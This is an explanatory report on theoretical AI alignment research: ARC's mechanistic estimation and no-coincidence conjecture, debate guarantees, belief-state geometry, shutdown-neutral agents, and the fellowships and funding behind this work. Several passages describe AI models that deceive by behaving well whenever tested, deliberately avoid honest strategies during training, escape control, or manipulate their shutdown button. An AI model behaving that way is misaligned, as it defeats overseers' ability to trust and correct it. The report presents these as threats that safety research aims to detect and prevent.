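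Sampling can also miss deception, because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that its developers try. ARC therefore wants "mechanistic" estimates, which roughly means that they never assume unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a program gives 0 or 1 for each string of $n$ bits, and a crude analysis suggests that the average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would put it at $100/2^n$, because it counts the 100 known cases and leaves the others at 0.

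That would be a terrible way to bet, but it forces researchers to find the reason for a pattern before they rely on it, and they need that reason if the pattern might break later. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, warns readers that it won't give them a complete sense of the concept.

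### The no-coincidence conjecture

This plan works only if the reasons exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous mathematical coincidence has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) presents ARC's attempt to make this idea precise for circuits.

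A reversible circuit turns each string of bits into another string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. Let $C: \{0,1\}^{3n} \to \{0,1\}^{3n}$ be such a circuit, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which takes a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

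- for every $C$ with property $P$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V(C, \pi) = 1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

If $n = 10$, the circuit handles 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs would be about 1,024, and the chance of getting none would be about $10^{-445}$. For any $n$, the chance of getting none would be about $e^{-2^n}$.

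Some circuits have the property anyway. One of them flips every bit, so an input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten ones. The advice for this circuit could be very short, since it only has to include the fact that every wire has a NOT gate. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described in advice of reasonable length, even if the structure is much less obvious.

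The 99% matters because a 100% version of the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that if short proofs can show which puzzles of some kind have solutions, short proofs can also show which have none. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP. The 99% version lets the algorithm $V$ accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit might leave its first $n$ bits alone and scramble the rest. If nothing else is known about such a circuit, it has about a 37% chance of having the property, so $V$ may have to accept all circuits of this kind, including those without the property.

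Neyman writes that ARC's belief in the conjecture is partly "load-bearing" for its belief in the whole agenda, and that ARC might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. He thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. Researchers might still find a particular $V$ that seems to work. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* contains a proof that, under one extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

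Random circuits are also very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They needed networks whose outputs look random, as a random circuit's do, so that a rare property would be a real coincidence. They showed that very wide, deep networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The tanh function meets this condition. The widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets it only if one subtracts about 0.4 from it. Dunbar and Aaronson suggest asking, for such a network, why none of a given set of inputs produces an output in which every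 number is negative.

If the conjecture is false, they argue, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect some inside AI models. If it is true, that is encouraging, but people may still be unable to find the advice. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what the program does. A network scrambled like that would defeat any analysis of the finished weights. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

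### Matching and beating sampling

In 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ is a question and $x$ is a random input. The principle is that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator $G$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ about as long as $\theta$ at most, such that $G$ takes no longer than running the network on about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and

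$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from sampling. ARC's first version had only one quantity to estimate, so $\pi$ could simply contain the answer. The question $c$ prevents this because a short $\pi$ can't contain the answers to every possible question.

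This version still doesn't help anyone find $\pi$. In ARC's second version, an algorithm builds the explanation alongside training and takes about as long as the training does. ARC thinks that even if this doubled the cost of making a model, it would be a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some quantities have no structure to exploit. It expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. That is a reasonable hope, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

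*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The method is more efficient than sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of neural network, when their weights are random.

This is easy for one neuron. If a ReLU neuron's input follows the standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Estimating that average to within about 0.01 by sampling takes roughly 3,400 samples. In a whole network, the inputs to later layers are only approximately normal, so Wu and colleagues track cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution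 is from normal. The algorithm starts with the known input distribution and calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, up to the output.

For a fixed number of layers, the new method provably takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width of the network and $\varepsilon$ is the typical error. This is faster by a factor of about $n$ than sampling, which takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$, but the method also worked in experiments with ReLU networks. In networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, it beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

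The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated an event's probability to within 30%, even when the event was 100 times too rare to show up in the samples that the same amount of computation could have produced. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, though this didn't beat ordinary training.

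The method has practical limits even for random networks. It often takes more wall-clock time than sampling because ARC has not optimized it for real hardware. Depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most $c_K (L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $K$ is the highest order of cumulant they track, and $c_K$ is a constant. With $K = 3$, making a network 16 times as deep raises this bound by a factor of 4,096. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the algorithms, says the methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes.

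Trained networks are even harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of training. ARC suspects that the advice should be some kind of compressed description of the weights, but its researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example. The 2026 result is therefore strong evidence that calculation can beat sampling in networks with no learned structure, but much weaker evidence that it can in the networks people want to align.

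### What counts as an explanation?

David Matolcsi, who had earlier criticised infra-Bayesianism, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) argues that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The full reason includes an American election and the events that led to it, which no analysis of the weights could recover. ARC would have to accept the pattern without explaining it, as what Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity.

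But if ARC accepts brute facts too freely, it could also accept "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" as one, which would let a deceptive model pass. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to accept.

At the time, ARC planned to avoid drawing one. An automated search would have a limited computing budget and a score for the quality of its explanations, and would explain the most important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design the score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If the score rewarded deeper explanations, the search might use up its budget trying to rediscover Newton's theory before it reached the part of the model that plans to deceive people.

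One reply was that ordinary training already solves a problem like this. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule, but gradient descent separates the two well enough, and a search for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that a network only has to learn what improves its predictions, whereas ARC's search would also have to explain any scheming, even where that doesn't help to account for the model's performance, while ignoring countless other things that don't help either. Matolcsi's answer seems right, and nothing in the reply addresses it.

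In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain *everything* about a purely computational system. In 2025 it might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a fact about chess without explaining it. Now it thinks a good estimator should be able to calculate how much less often a particular program beats a particular opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing the games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which words tend to follow "Barack", would be accepted without explanation.

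Among those facts, ARC would prefer simple ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to express. But "The data are such that this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, so a search for simple facts would avoid it.

This position is much clearer and also bolder. If ARC's methods fail on a chess program, ARC can no longer say that the unexplained part was an empirical regularity. But the new position only postpones Matolcsi's problem. Any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real data, as another ARC researcher conceded to him in 2025. The 2026 reply says that separating facts about the data from facts about the model is not ARC's main focus for now.

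Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the agenda as two bets. The first bet is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which in this case means training the network. He gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

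### Guarantees for debate

ARC wants to predict what a trained model will do. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for training procedures that are safe by design, before its members left to help found Resolution. Resolution describes an asymptotic guarantee as an assurance that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if quantities such as training time and amount of data are large enough.

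The best-developed candidate is debate. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, typically a person who couldn't answer it alone. If lies are harder to defend than truths, the systems should learn that honesty wins. A guarantee along these lines would need at least four things to be true:

1. An honest debater can win.
2. Winning honestly doesn't take far more computation than cheating.
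3. Training finds the honest strategy.
4. The model stays honest in use, and people use it where a few wrong answers do little harm.

Earlier versions of debate did not meet the second condition. Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the claim is false, but neither debater can tell which step is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake.

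Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Arb Research lists among the work of 2025, gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks the claim into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability of being right without having to say which one is wrong. If there are 1,000 steps, for example, the estimator could give each one a 99.9% chance of being right. It would then expect one mistake overall, so it can consistently reject the conclusion. The prover then has to pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is gains nothing from this.

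"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that, under a stability assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The assumption is that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps, and many sound arguments don't satisfy it. The debater who estimates these probabilities could also assign 99.9% to each step of a correct 1,000-step proof, and so cast doubt on a true conclusion. The theorem therefore helps only where a true answer has a fairly robust argument, and it isn't clear how many of the questions that matter for alignment have one.

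The third condition is the most difficult one for neural networks. Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on good strategies, but they have no such proof for neural networks. Resolution plans to assume that training works well enough rather than look for a proof. It would prove what follows from that assumption, then try to bring real training closer to it. Its founders acknowledge that debate is useless if the safe strategies exist but practical training can't reach them. A model might get stuck on a strategy that beats only its current opponent. A model that understood its situation might also deliberately avoid trying the honest strategies that training would reward.

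The fourth condition limits how useful debate would be even if it worked. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 answers will make about 100 mistakes in a million answers. That may be fine if the model suggests experiments and people check the results, but not if a single bad answer could let it escape control. Debate could make such answers rarer on average without ruling them out, which is one reason to want ARC's estimates of rare events as well.

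### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Simplex uses computational mechanics, a theory originally from physics, to study what networks represent. The theory's central object is the belief state, the probabilities an observer assigns to each hidden state a process could be in.

A machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone starts watching without knowing which step comes next.

| Symbols seen | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
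|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first, third and fifth rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the symbols after it. A good predictor therefore has to store more than the odds of the next symbol. Each row is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the next step. "1, 1" is at a corner, and "1, 0" is halfway along an edge.

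In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers to predict symbols from processes like this one. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle, the fractal appeared. The network had been trained only to predict the next symbol, without any information about the hidden states. In another process, the network also separated beliefs that imply the same next symbol but different later ones, as in the table.

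A network that predicts well must distinguish histories with different futures, so it should contain some such information. It is surprising, though, that the distances and angles match too. If the same is true of large models, researchers might be able to work out what a model believes about its situation, including whether it thinks people are testing it.

Language models are a much harder test because nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text. Researchers have to guess a small part of that process and look for the shape it implies. Finding a triangle would be weak evidence, since a model that distinguishes any three topics might produce one. A linear map can also recover information that the network never uses. To show that a model relies on a belief, researchers would need to change the belief inside the model and check that its later predictions change to match.

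### MIRI's old questions

Some researchers kept working on problems very similar to those in *Embedded Agency*. Abram Demski continued to study tiling, which concerns when an agent that can rewrite itself would choose to keep its values and its way of reasoning. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for the earlier work on proofs, but an agent can also have reasons to rewrite itself that are unrelated to proof.

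Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After the coin lands tails, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. An agent that foresaw this refusal would rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. An *updateless* agent chooses its whole policy at the start and sticks to it, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

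That works for an agent that can think everything through in advance, but real agents learn new facts and new mathematics as they go, and a policy based on their earliest beliefs might be a poor one. A useful theory would specify when a limited agent should trust a later version of itself that knows more, and when it should hold that version to an earlier commitment. Demski treats tiling as part of a wider question about trust, which includes people's trust in AI systems.

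Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter work on universal AI, the theory built around Hutter's AIXI. Critics say AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its own world, but many of their complaints had been informal. In a 2025 paper on AIXI's "embeddedness failures", Wyeth and Hutter tried to state these failures precisely and prove that they occur. They focused on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations, instead of treating its actions as choices made from outside the world.

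Also in 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor published a result on agents that have to model one another. No environment that AIXI considers contains another AIXI. The four researchers constructed a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses of agents that reason about that same class. Such agents can learn to predict each other, which ordinary AIXI can't do. However, these strategies are only computable in the limit, which means that a computer could keep revising its answer and would eventually settle on the right one, but with no way to tell when it had. The result shows that a consistent theory of such agents is possible, but it doesn't include a design that engineers could build.

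Elliott Thornley's proposal is the most practical of the group. It addresses the corrigibility problem, in which an agent gains by controlling its own shutdown button. Thornley suggests training agents to prefer one outcome to another only when they run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent would prefer doing its job well for an hour to doing it badly for an hour, but would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two.

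Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds $100 to the salary, but an extra $100 probably won't settle the choice for someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music. In the same way, Thornley's agent wouldn't accept even a small loss to run for longer.

In the earlier shutdown example, an ordinary agent will sometimes give up one of its 10 points to make a button press less likely. Thornley's agent compares the cases separately. If nobody presses the button, it gets 9 points instead of 10. If somebody does, it gets the same as before. Giving up the point never helps and in one case hurts, and Thornley adds a rule against choosing options like that. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, however many points it gets for shutdown. This removes the need to balance the two scores, which Soares and colleagues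 did in 2015.

Thornley and colleagues also proposed a way to train such agents. In a series of short runs, the reward for choosing a given run length shrinks each time the agent chooses it again. The agent does best by varying the length at random and doing its task well whichever length it gets. In experiments published in 2024, agents in simple grid worlds learned to do both. A much more capable model might learn to vary the length during training but still prefer to keep running elsewhere, which grid-world experiments can't test.

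In 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell objected on decision-theoretic grounds that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to filling them in, perhaps at random. A capable agent that did this might end up preferring to run for longer, which would give it a reason to resist being shut down.

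## Where did MIRI's researchers go, and how do new ones enter?

At least three people who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI continued that work after the team left in June 2024: Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. They had no shared employer until members of the old team regrouped at Resolution in 2026. Over the same two years, several short courses and fellowships for newcomers to theory opened or grew. Most last one to three months, and a newcomer can easily spend that long learning the background.

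### Two years without an institution

Demski had no grant when he wrote about leaving MIRI in August 2024, so he opened a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly sum. He didn't expect it to become his main income, though he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. The highest option was initially $50 a month, so he would have needed about 170 supporters at that level to earn $100,000 a year. Readers urged him to ask for more, and when he added a $500 option, someone chose it almost immediately.

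People inside and outside MIRI advised him to carry on with roughly the same research, and he planned to, but he wanted less secrecy. Private work at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. Something was supposed to happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secrecy slowed research significantly because outsiders couldn't respond to it, though some people at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, secrecy may explain some of the slow progress that MIRI's leaders blamed on the subject, though not all of it, since most of the agent foundations work was public.

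Supporters of the team set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, as a new home for it. AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, and the researchers seemed likely to keep applying for money separately. People discussing the plan had mostly agreed that each researcher should follow their own agenda under an umbrella organisation. This arrangement suits people who disagree about what to work on, but it probably makes fundraising harder, because a funder has to judge several small projects with no common plan.

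Some of the work was still published. Garrabrant and Eisenstat co-wrote the 2024 paper on factored space models, and Eisenstat wrote up condensation, his theory of concepts as a filing system. Magdalena Wache, a newcomer, did much of the work on factored spaces. She developed the formal theory in the summer of 2024 as a fellow at PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

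Demski continued to study tiling, and by 2026 he was getting more help from AI. AFFINE quotes him as saying that Claude 4.8, an Anthropic model, was "over some sort of tipping point" for him and that he could now keep making progress. It is unclear who funded the former MIRI researchers in this period, apart from Demski's Patreon and AFFINE's small grant.

### Should theory become a normal academic field?

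*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* is a written dialogue from November 2023, shortly before MIRI announced its change of strategy. In it, Matt MacDermott, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, discussed how the field should grow. They used "agent foundations" broadly, for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. They agreed to assume that the work was valuable and to discuss only how to strengthen it.

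MacDermott asked whether the field should keep its idiosyncratic form or become more like an ordinary academic field. He wrote that most accounts of how AI might go wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people would prefer they didn't, and that existing formal theories of agency do little to help prevent this. But few people had spent long looking for better theories, so there was little evidence that none existed. He wanted many people with different expertise to try, in the hope that a small fraction would discover something fundamental.

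Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted more scientists involved, but he had a much lower opinion of academia. He guessed that 90–95% of academic science was irrelevant, statistically unsound or bad in some other way. In his view, much progress comes from small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years, and outsiders often can't tell what these groups have achieved. He therefore wanted the field to think like a venture capitalist and bet on many specific projects. He acknowledged that outsiders also struggle to recognise frauds and people on the wrong track.

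Ammann wanted a wide range of methods but a fairly narrow set of questions, with close links to applied alignment work. She had seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to the risks from AI.

All three liked the idea of making many specific bets and disagreed mainly about recruitment. In the MATS programme, experienced alignment researchers mentor junior ones. MacDermott proposed a "Reverse MATS", in which a junior person who knew the alignment literature would assist an established expert in another field, such as information theory, and the two would look for a connection between that field and alignment. The assistant could point out problems that are obvious to alignment researchers, such as the possibility that a trained model's goal differs from what its training rewarded.

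Ammann doubted that junior researchers should be central to the plan, and put more weight on workshops, conferences and a community of peers. Gietelink Oldenziel argued that academics are persuaded by ideas, not money, and have to believe that a problem is interesting and solvable and, above all, that their own methods will work on it. He also wanted recruits who accepted that large language models were here to stay, and said some academics in AI departments still did not.

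They ran out of time before settling the question. One reader objected that nobody can build a field without a view about which problems matter, and would have preferred a dialogue about those problems. This is a good objection to betting widely, since even venture capitalists have to choose what to fund. But the field has at least one clear success of the kind MacDermott had in mind. Daniel Murfet was already a mathematician when he became interested in alignment, and he went on to lead much of the research applying singular learning theory to it.

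The argument continues among the people who run training programmes. Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, thinks AI safety researchers are mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues. AFFINE's organisers think pressure to produce recognisable results leads newcomers towards easier and less important problems.

### The routes into theory

| Programme | Participants | Length | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
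| PIBBSS fellowship, summer 2024 | 12 | 3 months | Researchers from other fields, typically with a PhD |
| PIBBSS fellowship, winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | About 3 months | PhD students, postdocs and people with similar experience |
| Dovetail fellowship, 2024–25 | 4 | 3 months, then an extension | People with strong mathematics and similar interests to Altair's |
| Dovetail fellowship, 2025–26 | 4–6 planned | 10 weeks, or up to a year for some | Undergraduates to postdocs who are ready for graduate mathematics |
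| ILIAD conferences, 2024 and 2025 | Over 100 planned each year | 5 days | Researchers interested in theoretical alignment |
| AFFINE seminar, 2026 | 30 | 1 month | Technically skilled people, with or without knowledge of AI safety |

The PIBBSS fellowship began in 2022 and takes people from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy and economics. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) runs the fellowship, which keeps the organisation's old name, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Applicants submit a personal statement, then develop a project and find a mentor over several interviews. The summer 2026 fellowship paid $4,000 a month plus help with housing.

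Only a minority of the fellows work on foundational theory. In 2024, three of the twelve projects were clearly of this kind. Wache worked on factored spaces, Mateusz Bagiński examined basic concepts of mind and agency with a former MIRI researcher as his mentor, and Yevgeny Liokumovich derived further terms in singular learning theory's formula for free energy. Most of the others had a more practical subject, such as cooperation between language models, and one fellow was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. PIBBSS noted that the projects had more to do with present-day AI than those of 2023.

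Liokumovich may do the most to enlarge the field, because he is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and was considering supervising PhD students in AI safety. His three-month fellowship could therefore lead to years of training for other people. Earlier fellowships also had some influence on theory. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by a donor, lists among PIBBSS's highlights Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics, which Simplex now pursues, and work on decision theory by Martín Soto, one of the critics of natural abstractions.

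Six of eight mentors who rated the outcomes in 2024 gave them at least 7 out of 10. One called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability. The mentors know the work well, but they are judging projects they supervised.

Altair's first fellowship at Dovetail had 14 applicants. He interviewed four and accepted three, who were joined by a participant from one of his earlier projects. They wrote four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair said the simplest reason was that they did not yet have results worth a paper.

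Altair thinks it takes about three months to learn enough agent foundations to start research. In that time, an experimental researcher can train a small model and write up whatever happens, but theory seems to take longer. He also partly blamed himself, writing that he hadn't produced a result in three years of research. Another explanation is that the fellows didn't work many hours. He spent about $24,000 on their pay at $25 an hour, which is roughly 240 hours each, or six weeks of full-time work. They also chose four different projects, so they couldn't help each other much and Altair struggled to follow them all.

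Dovetail planned to keep some people for up to a year in its next fellowship. The selection was thorough for such a short initial job, with three interviews and a written proposal for which applicants received £200. The fellows presented their work in early 2026. Dovetail's programme includes a talk by Santiago Cifuentes, who extended a 2025 theorem that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain broad set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. He extended it to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. The first group had no result of this sort, although Cifuentes had an existing theorem to build on.

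In its 2025 advertisement, Dovetail suggested that a fellow might try two open problems by Wentworth and Lorell, about deterministic natural latents and the largest redundant summary. In 2026 Lorell and Pochuev settled both with help from language models. Altair had wanted to pay people to translate two proofs into Lean, but gave up because it would have cost too much. Language models now do this kind of work. Newcomers can therefore get further with a precise problem than they could in 2024, but such problems are becoming a less reliable way to learn, since an AI system may solve them first.

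### ILIAD

The ILIAD conferences bring the separate theory programmes together. The first took place in Berkeley in late August 2024, two months after the team left MIRI. Confirmed speakers included Garrabrant, Kosoy, Wentworth, Murfet and Shai, along with the physicist James Crutchfield, a founder of computational mechanics. Participants run many of the sessions themselves. Tickets are free, and people can apply for help with travel costs. The organisers planned for 150–200 people at the third conference, in August 2026, up from targets of a little over 100 in each of the previous two years. These announced targets are not attendance counts, but they suggest that the organisers found plenty of demand.

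A conference can't teach a newcomer much in five days, and in 2026 the organisers added two longer programmes in London. The Iliad Intensive teaches subjects including learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations and debate for a month. The Iliad Fellowship, run with PrincInt, then offers three months of mentored research. The Intensive selects people who are strong in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. The Fellowship is more selective and looks for the sort of people who would do a doctorate in one of those subjects, though it doesn't require one. Someone who asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based mathematics would be enough for the Intensive was told that they would, and that Claude could fill in the rest.

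PrincInt has also helped create two-year postdoctoral positions in the mathematics of AI interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. These are much closer to the normal academic career that MacDermott asked about, and they avoid the main weakness of a three-month fellowship. But they require a doctorate, and most of the listed topics concern neural networks rather than idealised agents.

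### A seminar that asks for no results

In 2026 Bagiński, the former PIBBSS fellow, created a seminar for newcomers that reused the AFFINE name. Thirty participants stayed in a Czech country house from 28 April to 28 May, and the mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Richard Ngo. Participants taught each other much of the material, using an app where they could list topics they were willing to explain.

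The organisers did not ask for research, because they think the field still lacks a satisfactory statement of its central problem and that people who have to produce something within months will adopt an existing way of looking at it too early. The participants found this hard to believe at first and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Eventually the organisers told the participants that they were there for ambitious theory and that nobody expected significant progress in a month.

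AFFINE's case also depends on what AI can do. Language models are already very good at well-specified problems whose answers a computer can check, so the organisers expect people to be most useful for finding the right questions. What happened to Wentworth and Lorell's two problems supports the claim about language models. The claim about people is less certain, because AI systems may also get better at finding questions.

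It is also unclear whether anyone can teach this skill. When the organisers were raising money, the alignment researcher Johannes Mayer objected that they had no account of what makes someone good at alignment research. In his experience, students avoid the hard problem by turning to something with a clear path, such as learning linear algebra. Bagiński replied that he knew about this danger, and that people should first learn what others had tried and why it failed. He expected that most participants would not acquire the research skills Mayer had in mind, even over a full year. Mayer still thought the project worth doing and later became a mentor.

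A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. Participants who worked or wanted to work in governance or communication told the organisers that it had been much more useful than events about governance. The organisers don't put much weight on the scores. People who spend a month with friends in a country house will probably rate it highly whether or not they learn to do research.

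### What the alumni figures can show

By mid-2026 the PIBBSS fellowship had more than 73 alumni. PIBBSS says some have gone on to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford or Harvard, and others have started organisations, but it doesn't say how many did each. Dovetail, ILIAD and AFFINE have not published comparable information. Even a complete list of jobs would not show how many people a programme brought into the field, because these programmes choose people who are already able and interested.

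None of the programmes has published a comparison of its fellows' later careers with those of its best rejected applicants, which would help estimate how many careers it changed. Suppose 15 of 20 fellows are working in AI safety two years later. If 13 of the 20 best rejected applicants are too, the fellowship probably changed the careers of about two people. If only 3 are, it probably changed about twelve. Even then, a comparison between groups this small would be inconclusive, and Dovetail's first fellowship rejected only eleven people.

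Several programmes may also count the same person. In an analysis of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including PIBBSS, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. Bagiński, an example from theoretical research, was a PIBBSS fellow before he started AFFINE's seminar. His career is reasonable evidence that the fellowship helped one person stay in the field, but if every programme counts him, the field looks larger than it is.

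Dovetail's first fellowship paid for about half a person-year of theory, and AFFINE's seminar took thirty people for a month each. Short programmes like these can't replace the experience of a former MIRI researcher, who could easily have had ten years of it.

### Who pays for theory

Most of the announced grants for these programmes are small. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Altair $60,000 for Dovetail's first fellowship. PIBBSS had four funders in 2024, including that fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but still had to cancel its closing retreat to save money. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $326,630 for the five-day ILIAD conference in 2025, more than five times Dovetail's grant.

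It seems to be easier to raise money for a short event than for the longer work meant to follow it. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to run a seminar and up to $1.6 million for an 11-month fellowship afterwards for about ten of the participants. A private donor paid for the seminar, but the fellowship was still only a plan after the seminar ended. When the organisers sought money to prepare a second seminar, planned for January, they proposed to pay themselves the minimum wage. One explanation, given in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, is that the main funders of technical AI safety had moved towards applied research.

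British public money has filled part of the gap. ARIA, which also supported Kosoy, paid for Dovetail's second fellowship. Such funding can restrict who benefits. Dovetail especially sought people in the UK in 2025, and its 2026 fellowship was open only to UK residents, according to *Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website.

The largest programme that theorists could apply to is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has about £30 million. It also funds practical research, and the share that went to theory is unclear. Even a tenth would be £3 million, enough to pay 83 people for a year at Dovetail's full-time rate of £36,000. But if most of the theory money went to academics in areas such as complexity theory, it could greatly expand theoretical work on alignment without employing anyone in agent foundations.

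Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, makes a good case for funding outsiders in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside an AI company, a view he now calls "a bad take". He argues that companies are the best place for work that needs full access to the most capable models, but that their safety teams tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, and it isn't clear that those will be enough.

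## Why did several theory groups join one organisation in 2026?

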